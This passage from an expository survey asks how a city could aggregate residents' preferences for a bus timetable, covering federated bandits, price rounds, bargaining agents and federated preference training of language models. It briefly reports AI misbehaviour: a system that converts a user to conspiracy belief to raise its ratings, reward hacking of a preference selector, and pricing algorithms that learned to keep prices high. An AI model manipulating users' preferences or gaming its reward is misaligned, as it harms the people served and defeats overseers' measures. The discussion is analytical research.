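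Neither algorithm can predict the payoff of a timetable that the city hasn't tried. *A Simple and Provably Efficient Algorithm for Asynchronous Federated Contextual Linear Bandits* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the regression matrices to do this. Its algorithm assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features, such as waiting time and number of changes. An agent chooses the option with the highest predicted payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and adds the result to its own $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. It uploads these only when they contain enough new information to improve the weights noticeably. With $d$ features, the regret after $T$ decisions grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, as it would if one agent made all the decisions. The number of exchanges is at most about $dM^2$ for $M$ agents, ignoring logarithmic factors.

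The $M^2$ is only an upper limit, but for a million personal agents it is large enough to suggest running the algorithm between district aggregators instead. Each exchange also carries about $d^2$ numbers. *Scaling Federated Linear Contextual Bandits via Sketching* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the matrices and reports cutting computation and communication by more than 90% with little loss of reward. A more basic limitation is that both methods use the same weights for everyone. The nurse and the student don't value an early bus equally, so the features would have to describe the rider as well as the bus.

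Bandit methods also treat each situation as unaffected by earlier decisions. But if bad service leads someone to buy a car, a better timetable next month may not win that person back. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026) extends summary matrices to sequences in which each action affects the next situation. The value of an action today depends on the value of what follows, which agents can't calculate from an outdated model. The server therefore updates the last step first and sends the result to the agents, who use it to summarise the step before, and so on back to the beginning. The number of values they transmit grows only with the logarithm of the number of sequences. However, the theory assumes that each agent has its own environment, while riders in one city share the same streets.

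In *Fed-CausalDiff*, Li and Khalil (2026) train a model to simulate such sequences. Sites share the part of the model that describes what actions do and keep the part that describes local circumstances to themselves. Using data on students, hospital patients and online shoppers, Li and Khalil report more accurate estimates of effects than earlier methods. But they created their ten "sites" by dividing up existing datasets, and they compared policies using only two well-documented actions from each.

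### When the centre changes the people it is measuring

All these methods treat a rating as a measurement of the timetable, but over time the rating also measures how the timetable has affected the riders.

People can react quickly to what the centre does. If it announces that the 8.10 bus will be crowded, so many may avoid it that it runs half empty. Geiger, Besserve and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory*, study such forecasts and test one in a large cafeteria. They prove that a forecaster who sees only totals can allow for people's reactions and still make a forecast that comes true, as long as users are varied enough not to all react in the same way. Everyone then makes the best choice available given what the others do. But an accurate forecast isn't evidence that the outcome is good for the group. For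 example, a city that expects little demand for a late bus may run it so rarely that hardly anyone uses it, which makes the forecast accurate.

Preferences change more slowly and are harder to deal with. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that people choose content partly because of their existing interests, which the content then alters. A repeated choice may therefore reflect what someone wanted all along, earlier exposure, or both. In the bus city, people who lose their evening service may stop going out and take up other habits, then rate the timetable 7 two years later. A randomised trial could correctly find that the ratings had recovered without showing whether the service had improved or the riders had learned to expect less.

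A centre that optimises later ratings may even be rewarded for causing such changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up the ratings as they come in, it does best over three or more steps by converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

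Judging everything by Bob's original preferences avoids that outcome, but if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that a system tied to a society's past preferences fits that society less and less well as it changes. Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives a system could pursue when people's preferences change. Each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations.

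A more modest approach is to limit the influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast a system moves people's preferences, compared with where they would have gone under a baseline policy. When preferences are hidden, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation. A city that runs randomised trials can use riders on unchanged routes as the baseline. Every few months, the agents could ask riders in both groups to choose between the same two timetables and send the centre only the counts. If the two groups began to choose differently, the city would know that the trial was changing what people want. It would still have to decide whether the change was harmful or whether people had just discovered that they like living near a good bus service.

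## Can rounds of short questions replace full reports?

The centre can ask every local agent the same short question, use the answers to choose the next question, and stop once it knows enough to decide, so an agent doesn't have to put everything its person wants into one report. Economists have mostly studied a version in which the centre names a price and each agent says how much its person wants at that price. This version works well for dividing something up, such as electricity, but badly for choosing something everyone shares, such as a bus timetable.

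### Sharing a battery

Suppose three households share a battery that holds 12 units of electricity for the evening. A household that takes $x$ units gets utility

$$u(x) = ax - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

where $a$ is 8 for the first household, 6 for the second and 4 for the third. A little more electricity is worth $a - x$ per unit, so it is worth less the more a household already has.

The centre doesn't know these formulas. It announces a price $p$ per unit, and each agent replies with the amount its household would take at that price. Taking more is worthwhile as long as $a - x$ exceeds $p$, so the reply is $a - p$, or zero if $p$ is higher than $a$. The centre raises the price if the replies add up to more than 12 units, and lowers it if they add up to less. In this example, the price starts at zero and changes each round by 0.2 times the excess demand.

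| Round | Price | Replies | Total | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8, 6, 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 6.8, 4.8, 2.8 | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 6.32, 4.32, 2.32 | 12.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.872 | 6.128, 4.128, 2.128 | 12.384 | 0.384 |
| Final | 2 | 6, 4, 2 | 12 | 0 |

Each round moves the price 60% of the remaining way to 2. At that price, total utility is 52, compared with 48 if each household took four units. The centre uses only the totals, so an aggregator can add up the replies before they reach the centre, and cryptography can hide each household's reply even from the aggregator.

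Large price changes can prevent the price from settling. If the centre used 0.8 instead of 0.2, the price would rise to 4.8, demand would fall to 4.4 units, the price would return to zero, and the cycle would repeat forever. Smaller steps are safer but slower. Nesterov and Shikhman give a method for a whole market in which, in the worst case, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of price updates. Software can answer thousands of such questions in an evening, which no household would do by hand.

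### Splitting one problem into three

The centre wants to maximise $u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + u_3(x_3)$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 12$. Without the limit of 12 units, each household could solve its own part. The trick is to replace the limit with a charge of $p$ for each unit used:

$$L = \sum_i u_i(x_i) + p\Big(12 - \sum_i x_i\Big) = 12p + \sum_i \big[u_i(x_i) - p\,x_i\big]$$

Each bracket now concerns a single household, so its agent can maximise it alone. Engineers call this dual decomposition. At any non-negative price, the maximum of $L$ is an upper limit on the total utility the households could reach with 12 units, so the centre looks for the price that minimises this limit. Whenever demand exceeds 12, the centre raises the price because this lowers the limit. In the example, the limit falls from 58 at a price of zero to 52 at a price of 2, which is the total utility the households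 reach.

The method extends to many resources. In lecture slides for a Stanford engineering course, Boyd applies it to a communications network in which each link has its own price. A sender needs to know only the sum of the prices along its route. A city could price stretches of crowded road in the same way.

### From Hayek to a planner who uses prices

Arguing against central planning, Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications". Six years later, *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1951) described how a planner could use prices. A central board announces how much society values a little more of each activity, and a separate authority sets the price of each input. Plant managers expand an activity when its value exceeds its cost and cut it back when it doesn't. They need to know only their own technology,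 and the price-setters only the excess demand in their own markets.

Arrow and Hurwicz proved that this process finds the best plan if it starts close enough to that plan. When extra units never lose value, however, the price may never settle. For example, a household that valued every unit at exactly 3 would want all it could get at a price of 2.99 and nothing at 3.01, so the price could swing back and forth. Arrow and Hurwicz changed the mathematical form of the constraints to prevent this. According to an account published by the Econometric Society, they found convergence hard to prove in general for an economy with many connected markets, but they proved it for several important cases.

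The centre can also ask what extra electricity is worth to a household instead of how much it would take. *Quantity Adjustments in Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1975) examines such a procedure, proposed by the economist Marglin. It starts from any split of all 12 units, such as four each. The agents report that a little more would be worth 4, 2 and 0 per unit, which averages 2. Each household's share then changes in proportion to the gap between its own value and the average. If each share changes by the full gap, the new split is 6, 4 and 2.

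Marglin's procedure never allocates more electricity than the battery holds, whereas demands in the first round of the price method add up to 18 units. The agents' task is also easier, because they only have to judge the value of small changes. Arrow's reservation was that, with many resources, the centre has to fit a regression at every step, while the price method only requires it to add up demands. This extra work matters much less with today's computers, and aggregators could still combine the reports on their way to the centre, because the regression uses sums of products.

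### What any efficient procedure has to reveal

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the outcome with the highest total utility must also reveal prices that support that outcome, however cleverly it chooses its questions and even if every agent is honest.

"Prices" here has a broad meaning, with a separate price for each person and each possible outcome. The prices support outcome $k$ if everyone likes $k$ best after paying and no other outcome would bring in more money in total. The proof builds such prices from the agents' messages.

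1. Suppose the messages have established that $k$ is the best outcome.
2. For each agent and each alternative, find the largest gain from switching to that alternative that is consistent with the agent's messages. Make this gain the agent's price for the alternative, and set the price of $k$ to zero.
3. Nobody's true gain from switching can exceed the price, so everybody likes $k$ best after paying.
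4. Each agent answers from its own person's preferences, so the largest gains could all be true at once. Since $k$ would still be the best outcome, the gains for any alternative must add up to zero or less. No alternative therefore brings in more money than $k$.

In a later survey, Segal describes the result as a formal version of Hayek's insight. But the result doesn't show that ordinary markets are efficient, or that the messages will be short. For the battery, one number is enough for all three households, but in other problems the supporting prices can be as long as a full report.

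The difference is clearest with indivisible items. Thirty different items make more than a billion possible bundles, and the value of an item to a person can depend on which others come with it. Nisan and Segal show that, in the worst case, finding the best division between two people takes as much communication as listing one person's value for every bundle. Even guaranteeing a better result than selling everything as a single lot takes communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

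If the items are identical, finding the exact best division still takes as much communication as fully describing one person's preferences. But the number of bits needed to get within any chosen percentage of the best division's value grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Short questions can therefore replace full reports for something like electricity, if a nearly optimal division is good enough.

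### Where a single price fails

Riders on the same bus route share one timetable, so they can't each choose a different amount of service. Suppose the three households, with the same utility formulas, have to choose how many hours of late bus service to share, and each hour costs 6. The best choice is four hours, because a little more service is then worth 4, 2 and 0 per hour to the three households, which adds up to the cost. But if each household pays 2 per hour, they ask for six, four and two hours. They all ask for four only if they pay 4, 2 and 0 per hour, respectively.

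Economists call these personal charges Lindahl prices. Agents could find them through a similar exchange. The centre would announce the average request, and each agent would raise its own price if it had asked for more than that, or lower it if it had asked for less. But a household could pretend not to care about the bus, pay nothing and ride it anyway.

A whole timetable is harder still, because riders can't just ask for more or less of it. Suppose the city must find the best of 16 timetables for $n$ riders, whose utilities could follow any pattern. A full report contains 15 numbers per rider, since only the differences between timetables matter. Nisan and Segal's lower bound here is $15(n-1)$ numbers, so rounds of questions can save at most one rider's report. The city would do better to ask for rough ratings once and accept a slightly worse timetable.

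Indivisible choices can leave a market without any suitable price. Suppose a shared car charger has two free hours. One household values the pair at 3, but a single hour is useless to it. Its neighbour needs only one hour and values either at 2. The best use is to give both hours to the first household. To keep the neighbour from buying, each hour must cost at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4, which is more than the first household will pay. A separate price for the pair solves the problem here, but the number of possible packages grows exponentially with the number of hours.

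Differences in wealth are a problem only if households actually pay. The centre could use the price only to calculate each household's share and hand out the electricity free, but it would then depend on agents not exaggerating. If households do pay, richer ones can outbid poorer ones with the same needs. Suppose two households share 10 units and both have $a = 8$, but money matters twice as much to the poorer one. At price $p$, the richer household takes $8 - p$ units and the poorer one takes $8 - 2p$. The price settles at 2, so the richer household gets six units and the poorer one gets four. Their total utility from electricity is 54, compared with 55 if they had five units each.

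However, the outcome depends heavily on what the city does with the money. The households pay 20 in total. If the city gave 10 back to each, both would be slightly better off than with five units each, because the extra money would more than make up for the poorer household's lost electricity. If the city kept the money, the poorer household would be much worse off.

The method also assumes that nobody can move the price alone. *Lectures on the Theory of Competitive Equilibrium* (Arrow, 1962) lists this condition as part of perfect competition. The first household in the battery example is large enough to break it. If that household held its demand down to 4.5 units, the price would settle at 1.25 instead of 2. Its utility minus its payment would rise from 18 to 20.25, while total utility would fall from 52 to about 50.3. Among a million households of similar size, this gain would almost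 disappear.

But a million agents can behave like one large agent if they run on the same model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that prices stay informative if each consumer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average zero. In the battery example, suppose every agent overestimates $a$ by 1. The households still get 6, 4 and 2 units, but the price settles at 3, so the city would overestimate what a bigger battery is worth. Hadfield and Koh also cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of this from German petrol stations. Agents acting for buyers might similarly learn to hold demand down together.

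### Agents that bargain with each other

If local agents become capable enough, they might not need the centre to announce prices. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. It builds on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce the deal. Krier expects agents to make most of this very cheap. For example, a delivery firm's agent could see that families on a street charge for diesel fumes, and either pay them or choose another route.

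Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect agents to cut these costs. An agent can negotiate with many parties at once for months, because its time costs little. But they point out that agents could also supply the long lists of preferences that central matching systems need and people find too tiring to write. Easier communication therefore helps central matching as well as bargaining, so it doesn't show which arrangement is better.

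Krier's own solution for shared decisions looks rather like a small centre, since software collects a number from each agent and announces one price. If a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood, a single owner can hold out for an absurd sum. Krier proposes that owners privately enter the least they would accept, and that the software combine the entries into one offer. He argues that honesty would be the best strategy because everyone gets the same price, but that seems too optimistic, since an owner whose entry sets the common price could gain by raising it.

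Bargaining also becomes crowded when everyone has an agent. A million riders form about 500 billion pairs, whereas setting a price takes only one reply from each rider per round. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to participants fell by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. The exact figures depend on how the simulation limits contractors' attention, but the problem seems real, since Shahidi and colleagues describe employers who already struggle with large numbers of AI-written job applications.

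Unequal agents are a more serious worry. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and warns that very frequent negotiation could multiply this advantage. Krier suggests public funding for basic agents, much as governments fund public defenders, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But Shahidi and colleagues observe that an agent may perform better with more computing power, which richer users can buy. Price rounds offer some protection, because an agent that only has to say how much its household would take has little use for negotiating skill.

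People could also instruct their agents to be stubborn. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone chooses a tougher bargainer and good deals fall through. If two agents each insist on at least 60% of the gain from a deal, they cannot agree.

Finally, bargaining needs rules that the bargainers can't supply. Krier accepts that somebody must first decide whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours a right to make noise, and that this choice affects who ends up richer. He also wants courts to enforce agreements and the state to forbid some actions however much someone would pay to do them. Tomašev and colleagues add that safeguards must be in place beforehand, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person could step in. In the bus city, agents could bargain over a late bus only after somebody had decided whether the nurse is entitled to one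 or has to pay for it.

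## How does federated learning train a shared model on preferences that conflict?

In the methods so far, local agents have mostly sent the centre answers or statistics. They could also jointly train a model that learns from everybody's choices how riders judge a timetable. If the nurse always picks the earlier bus and the student the later one, their choices push the model in opposite directions, and the averaged model can be useless for predicting what anyone wants. It can still be an excellent starting point for training a model of each person. Such a starting point helps a personal agent much more than it helps a centre that has to choose one timetable.

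### One round of federated averaging

The usual way to train such a shared model is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced along with federated learning. Each round of training has three steps.

1. The server picks some phones at random and sends them the current model, which is a list of numbers, $w_t$.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data. It repeatedly replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$. Here $F_k(w)$ measures the model's errors on phone $k$'s data, the gradient $\nabla F_k(w)$ shows how each number affects those errors, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
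3. The phones send back their new models, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages them:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples on phone $k$ and $n$ is the total for all the phones in that round.

If every phone took a single step using all its data, the result would be the same as one step of training on those phones' pooled data. Phones usually take many steps per round to reduce communication, which let McMahan and colleagues train in 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. But the phones' models diverge during those steps, and the average of two neural networks can be much worse than either. McMahan and colleagues averaged two models for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different 600 examples. The average was bad when the two models had started from different random numbers, but considerably better than either model alone when they had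 started from the same ones. This is why every round starts all the phones from the same model.

The weights $n_k/n$ give every example equal influence, which makes sense for recognising digits. When the examples are preferences, the weights act as a voting rule in which a rider whose agent has recorded 500 choices counts ten times as much as one whose agent has recorded 50.

### From people's choices to a language model

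*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used federated averaging to train a language model on private preferences. In its simpler method, FedBis, each user asks questions on a phone, sees two answers to each and picks the better one. The phones then train a shared "selector", a model that reads both answers and predicts which one a person would pick. The selector serves the same purpose as a reward model but needs less computing, because it compares the two answers in one pass instead of scoring each separately. Every pair appears in both orders during training so that the selector doesn't learn to favour whichever answer comes first.

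The rest happens on the server, without the phones. The language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the selector picks the better answer from each pair. Direct preference optimisation then trains the language model on those picks by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer the selector picked and $y^-$ the one it rejected. The language model gave an answer probability $\pi_0$ before this training and gives it $\pi$ now, and the setting $\beta$ controls how far it moves. The quantity falls as picked answers become more likely than they used to be, relative to rejected ones. The language model therefore learns from an imitation of people's choices and never from the choices themselves.

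Wu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this approach. Users may disagree, and a language model trained against a single selector can learn to write answers that the selector picks but that are no better, a problem known as reward hacking. Their second method, FedBiscuit, therefore trains an odd number of selectors, such as three or five. After a warm-up, each phone tests every selector on choices held back from training and reports the errors to the server. The server assigns each phone to the selector that fits it best, then moves phones out of crowded groups until the groups are equal in size. Each group trains its own selector by federated averaging, and the server regroups the phones from time to time. The selectors then judge the language model's answers by majority vote.

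One test used 53 annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Before training, summaries by the language model LLaMA-2-7B beat human-written ones 76.8% of the time, as judged by another model. The best results after training were 91.9% with FedBis and 91.3% with FedBiscuit. FedBis did better than FedBiscuit with two of the three models that Wu and colleagues tried as selectors. Training the language model itself on the phones, a more direct method, reached only 77.0%. On general questions, LLaMA won 4.8% of comparisons against GPT-4 before training, 5.3% with FedBis and 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The difference between FedBis and FedBiscuit on these questions is about as large as the margin of error.

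Both methods clearly improved the language model on summaries, but neither test shows much about conflict, because hardly anyone in either test wanted opposite things from the same answer. In the summary test, the annotators met periodically to agree on standards, which Wu and colleagues suggest is why grouping them didn't help. For the general questions, the researchers divided Reddit discussions among 200 simulated users, mostly by topic, and treated the answer with more likes as the preferred one.

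FedBiscuit's vote also has the same weakness as districts that forward only their winner, because each selector gets one vote regardless of how strongly its group feels. Everyone receives the same language model.

### Letting groups score the answers

A shared model can give different people different predictions. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a predictor that is given a few survey questions with a group's answers, then estimates how that group would answer a new question. Two groups that disagree can both train it because it receives different examples for each. The summaries in PLUS similarly let one reward model serve both the nurse and the student.

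Each client in this system is a whole group of survey respondents. Some groups trained the predictor by federated averaging on their answers to the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and it was tested on other groups' answers. It matched those answers about 4% better than a predictor trained on pooled data, and was about equally accurate for different groups. It reportedly learned 46% faster, because it needed 634 rounds while the pooled predictor needed 1,180 passes through its data. But each round included six passes through every group's data, so it probably needed more computing than the pooled predictor.

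The same researchers then used these predictors to train a language model, in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025). The server's model answers a survey question, each country's predictor scores the answer, and the countries return only their scores, or rewards. The server has to turn these into one number before it can train the model. A formula from earlier work covers the obvious choices:

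$$R_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is country $i$'s reward and $N$ is the number of countries. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $R_\alpha$ is the average reward. When $\alpha$ is very negative it approaches the lowest reward, and when $\alpha$ is very large it approaches the highest. Suppose one answer gets rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 from three countries, and another gets 0.6 from each. The average favours the first answer, 0.7 to 0.6, and the lowest reward favours the second, 0.6 to 0.3.

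Srewa and colleagues added an adaptive rule, roughly a weighted average that gives more weight to countries where the model has earned low rewards so far. A country with an average past reward of 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of a country with 0.9. The table shows results for a task in which the model ranked the possible answers to each question by popularity and earned a reward for each answer it put in the right place. "Fine-tuning only" is the model before training on the countries' rewards, when it had been trained on preferences averaged over the whole population.

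| How the server combines rewards | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-off country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Lowest reward | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest reward | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Average reward | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive rule | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best average and the best fairness index, but the worst-off country did slightly better under plain averaging. The fairness index can be misleading here because it measures only how equal the rewards are. It is $1/(1+c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean, so it would be a perfect 1 if every country did equally badly. It can also be high when rewards differ widely. For example, two countries with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 have an index of 0.92.

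*APPA* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested a revised adaptive rule on three language models and added surveys of American demographic groups. The rule raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In both studies, however, the rewards measure how well the language model agrees with the predictors, and nobody from the countries or groups judged its answers.

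*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining clients' reward models without averaging them. Each client uploads a reward model, and the clients jointly train a small "router" that weights the reward models for a given picture and answer. This works well if clients have different expertise, because the router can rely on a medical client's reward model for a medical image. A later version of the paper gives a harder example, in which two clients look at the same driving photograph and one wants a full description while the other wants a short warning about hazards. Neither is more expert than the other, so the router's weights would determine whose preference wins, and in a city that decision shouldn't be hidden inside a neural network.

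### Why an average of opposites can be useful

All of these systems try to get one good model out of people who disagree. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead asked which shared model would be best for each person to adapt. They had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of answers to 52,000 questions. In half the pairs, one answer was elementary and the other was at PhD level. In the rest, one was humorous and the other wasn't. They split 40 simulated users into four groups of ten, one for each combination of tastes, so for any pair, half the users would pick one answer and half the other.

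The researchers compared three reward models as starting points. Each user then trained a copy for ten steps on their own choices.

| Starting model | Accuracy before personal training | Accuracy after ten steps | Share of wrong predictions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.45% | 52.15% | 21% |
| A separate model for each group | 92.20% | 91.45% | 26% |
| One model, federated averaging | 50.40% | 93.45% | 92% |

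At first, the averaged model predicted what users wanted no better overall than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. After ten steps it predicted better than the separate models, even though the researchers had built those from the true groups, which nobody would know in practice.

Kim and colleagues explain this by dividing what a reward model learns into two parts. The model has to detect how the two answers differ, for example in difficulty, and learn which side of that difference the user prefers. Averaging strengthens the first part, because all users need it, but cancels the second, because they disagree about it.

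A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose it scores a timetable as $a \times v \times x$, where $x$ is how early the first bus leaves, $a$ is how strongly the model registers earliness, and the sign of $v$ determines whether earliness counts for or against a timetable. Given two timetables whose values of $x$ differ by 1, the nurse always picks the earlier one and the student always picks the later one. Training uses the standard loss for reward models, with a step size of 1.

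| Model | $a$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model at the start | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse's copy after one step | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student's copy after one step | 1 | −0.5 |
| Nurse's copy after two steps | 1.19 | 0.88 |
| Student's copy after two steps | 1.19 | −0.88 |
| Average after two steps | 1.19 | 0 |

Earliness matters to both of them, so both copies learn to represent it more strongly, and the increase in $a$ remains after averaging. The two values of $v$ cancel, so after five such rounds $v$ is still zero, while $a$ is about 1.9. The shared model can't predict which timetable anyone would pick, but a single training step on the nurse's own choices now separates the two timetables by 1.8 points, compared with 0.5 at the start.

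The second local step is essential because if the server had averaged the copies after one step, it would have got back exactly the model it sent out. *FedAvg with Fine Tuning* (2022) proves a similar result for linear regression with clients that share the same underlying features. Federated averaging learns those features if each client takes at least two steps per round, but fails if each takes only one. In an earlier version of the reward-model experiments, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) varied the number of local steps from 1 to 30. With one step, the averaged model was about as good a starting point as the pooled one, and its advantage over the pooled model grew with the number of steps.

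Internal measurements from the later study support this account. When the averaged model was wrong about a pair, its scores for the two answers differed by only 2.3 points on average, so a small change was enough to reverse their order. The pooled model was confident even though it had been trained on contradictory choices, with an average gap of about 16 points whether it was right or wrong. The averaged model's gradient also changed much less from one step to the next, so successive steps kept moving the model in the same direction instead of partly cancelling out.

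The averaged model wasn't completely neutral. Its initial accuracy ranged from about 20% in one group to about 80% in the group with the opposite tastes, which average to 50%. Its two-point lead over the separate models is weak evidence that it was better, because the lead comes from a single run and amounts to 40 of the 2,000 test pairs. Each separate model also learned from only a quarter of the users, so the shared model may have gained from seeing more data. The main result, that opposed users didn't need to be kept apart, seems much more reliable than the exact ranking.

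### When one group is larger

The two sides cancel out only if they are equally strong. In the two-number model, three nurses and one student would give an average $v$ of 0.44 after the first round, and the student's copy would start the next round on the wrong side.

Kim and colleagues tested this by changing the groups to 15, 15, 5 and 5 users, so that 30 wanted elementary answers and 10 wanted PhD-level ones. After 200 rounds, the averaged model was right 61.80% of the time, and ten steps of personal training left it at 61.75%. Before that training, its accuracy was close to 98% for users who liked elementary, humorous answers and about 10% for those with the opposite tastes. Personal training moved the scores in the right direction for nearly all of the wrong predictions, but the gap between scores was now 27 points instead of 2.3, so only 2% of those predictions changed.

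The remedy was to choose the five users in each round so that every group supplied at least one. This change alone raised accuracy after ten steps from 61.75% to 92.35%.

A real server wouldn't have the groups in advance, so the full method, FedGD, spends the first half of training finding them. Much as in FedBiscuit, users join whichever of several models predicts their choices best. FedGD then discards those models and trains a new one, sampling the groups evenly and giving each group that takes part in a round equal weight in the average. In the test, it found all four groups exactly. High accuracy didn't depend on this, since allowing only two groups still gave 91.0% after ten steps, and allowing three gave 92.8%. With two, FedGD separated users by the difficulty they preferred, which was unevenly split, but kept users who liked jokes together with the equal number who disliked them.

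Longer training also helped. When plain averaging ran for 400 rounds instead of 200, it reached 90.55% after ten steps despite the uneven groups, and 93.80% after 80 steps, practically the same as FedGD's 93.75%. Uneven groups seem to slow this kind of training but not prevent it. A better starting point is still useful for a phone that can only do a little training.

### A hidden variable for each person

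Retraining a copy of the model for each user isn't the only way to personalise it. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, describe each user with a hidden variable, $z$, a list of 32 numbers that software infers from the user's choices. Their method, FedVPA-GP, adjusts the selector's prediction with it:

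$$\text{scores}(A, B \mid z) = \text{scores}_{\text{base}}(A, B) + f(z)$$

The server later trains a language model that also takes $z$ as an input, so different users can get different answers from the same model. Once a new user has made enough choices for the software to estimate $z$, the model can adapt to them without retraining.

When each user has made only a few choices, such methods tend to give everybody nearly the same $z$, a failure called posterior collapse. FedVPA-GP tries to prevent this in two ways. Each phone starts from a mixture of other users' estimates instead of a standard bell curve, and learns which of those users to rely on. The server also sorts users into clusters, and training pulls each user's $z$ towards a reference point for their cluster while keeping the reference points far apart.

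Koo and colleagues used a dataset of comparisons, some favouring helpful answers and others harmless ones, and gave each simulated user only one kind. With ten users and Gemma-2B, the model trained with FedVPA-GP beat a frozen baseline 73% of the time on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4o. FedBiscuit scored 52% and 82%. With 100 users, each of whom had less data, FedVPA-GP fell to 60% and 92%, and FedBiscuit to 43% and 76%. FedVPA-GP scored only two or three points lower for users who had not taken part in training. It also stayed well ahead of FedBiscuit when one kind of user outnumbered the other by four to one.

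The formula is puzzling because $f(z)$ adds the same amounts to options A and B whichever answers are in those positions, so a fixed $z$ can't by itself make the selector favour the more helpful answer. During training, the software infers $z$ from individual pairs and the user's choice in each, which may explain some of what the selector learns. The test was also easy for a method with two reference points, because it included exactly two kinds of user.

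FedVPA-GP also requires separate information about each user. Every phone sends the server a 256-byte description of its user's $z$, and the server clusters these descriptions and passes them on to other phones. It couldn't do this with only a total over many users. In the bus city, the descriptions could reveal which riders work nights.

### Simulated tastes and real ones

The large gains in these studies come from users whose disagreements the researchers built in. In the FedGD experiment, a simulated user who prefers PhD-level answers picks them in all 1,300 of the choices it supplies.

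Kim and colleagues also tested the methods on data from real people, 34 of the annotators who had compared Reddit summaries. They supplied an average of more than 4,000 choices each, but the gains were still small. After 240 steps of personal training, accuracy was 64.4% for FedGD, 63.0% for plain federated averaging and 61.0% for pooled training. A model trained only on each annotator's own choices reached 54.6%. FedBiscuit's separate models got worse with personal training, falling from 59.1% to 57.1%. Larger models did better. With Gemma-2B, FedGD reached 72.4% and plain averaging 71.5%. These differences are small compared with the spread between annotators, and the main comparison used a single run.

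Annotators who have agreed on common standards for a good summary may have little left to personalise. Bus riders probably disagree more consistently, because working nights gives someone a lasting reason to want an early bus. But no rider will make a thousand choices between timetables. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) addresses this shortage by training a shared starting point for each cluster of users and adapting it with only 20 examples per person. It groups users by the goal on which the model currently serves them worst, taking into account how much each user cares about that goal. In a preliminary test with 15 simulated clients, starting from a shared model improved a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness by 12.6% over each client training alone. But these clients all want the same things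 in different proportions. Nurses and students who want opposite things from one bus are a harder case, and no study covered here tested such people with so few examples.

### One timetable for everyone

A chatbot can give the nurse and the student different answers, but the city has to publish one timetable, which riders can't each adapt for ten steps. It would therefore be a mistake for the city to rely on the averaged model's predictions. The model gives two timetables nearly equal scores both when nobody cares which one runs and when half the city badly needs one and half the other.

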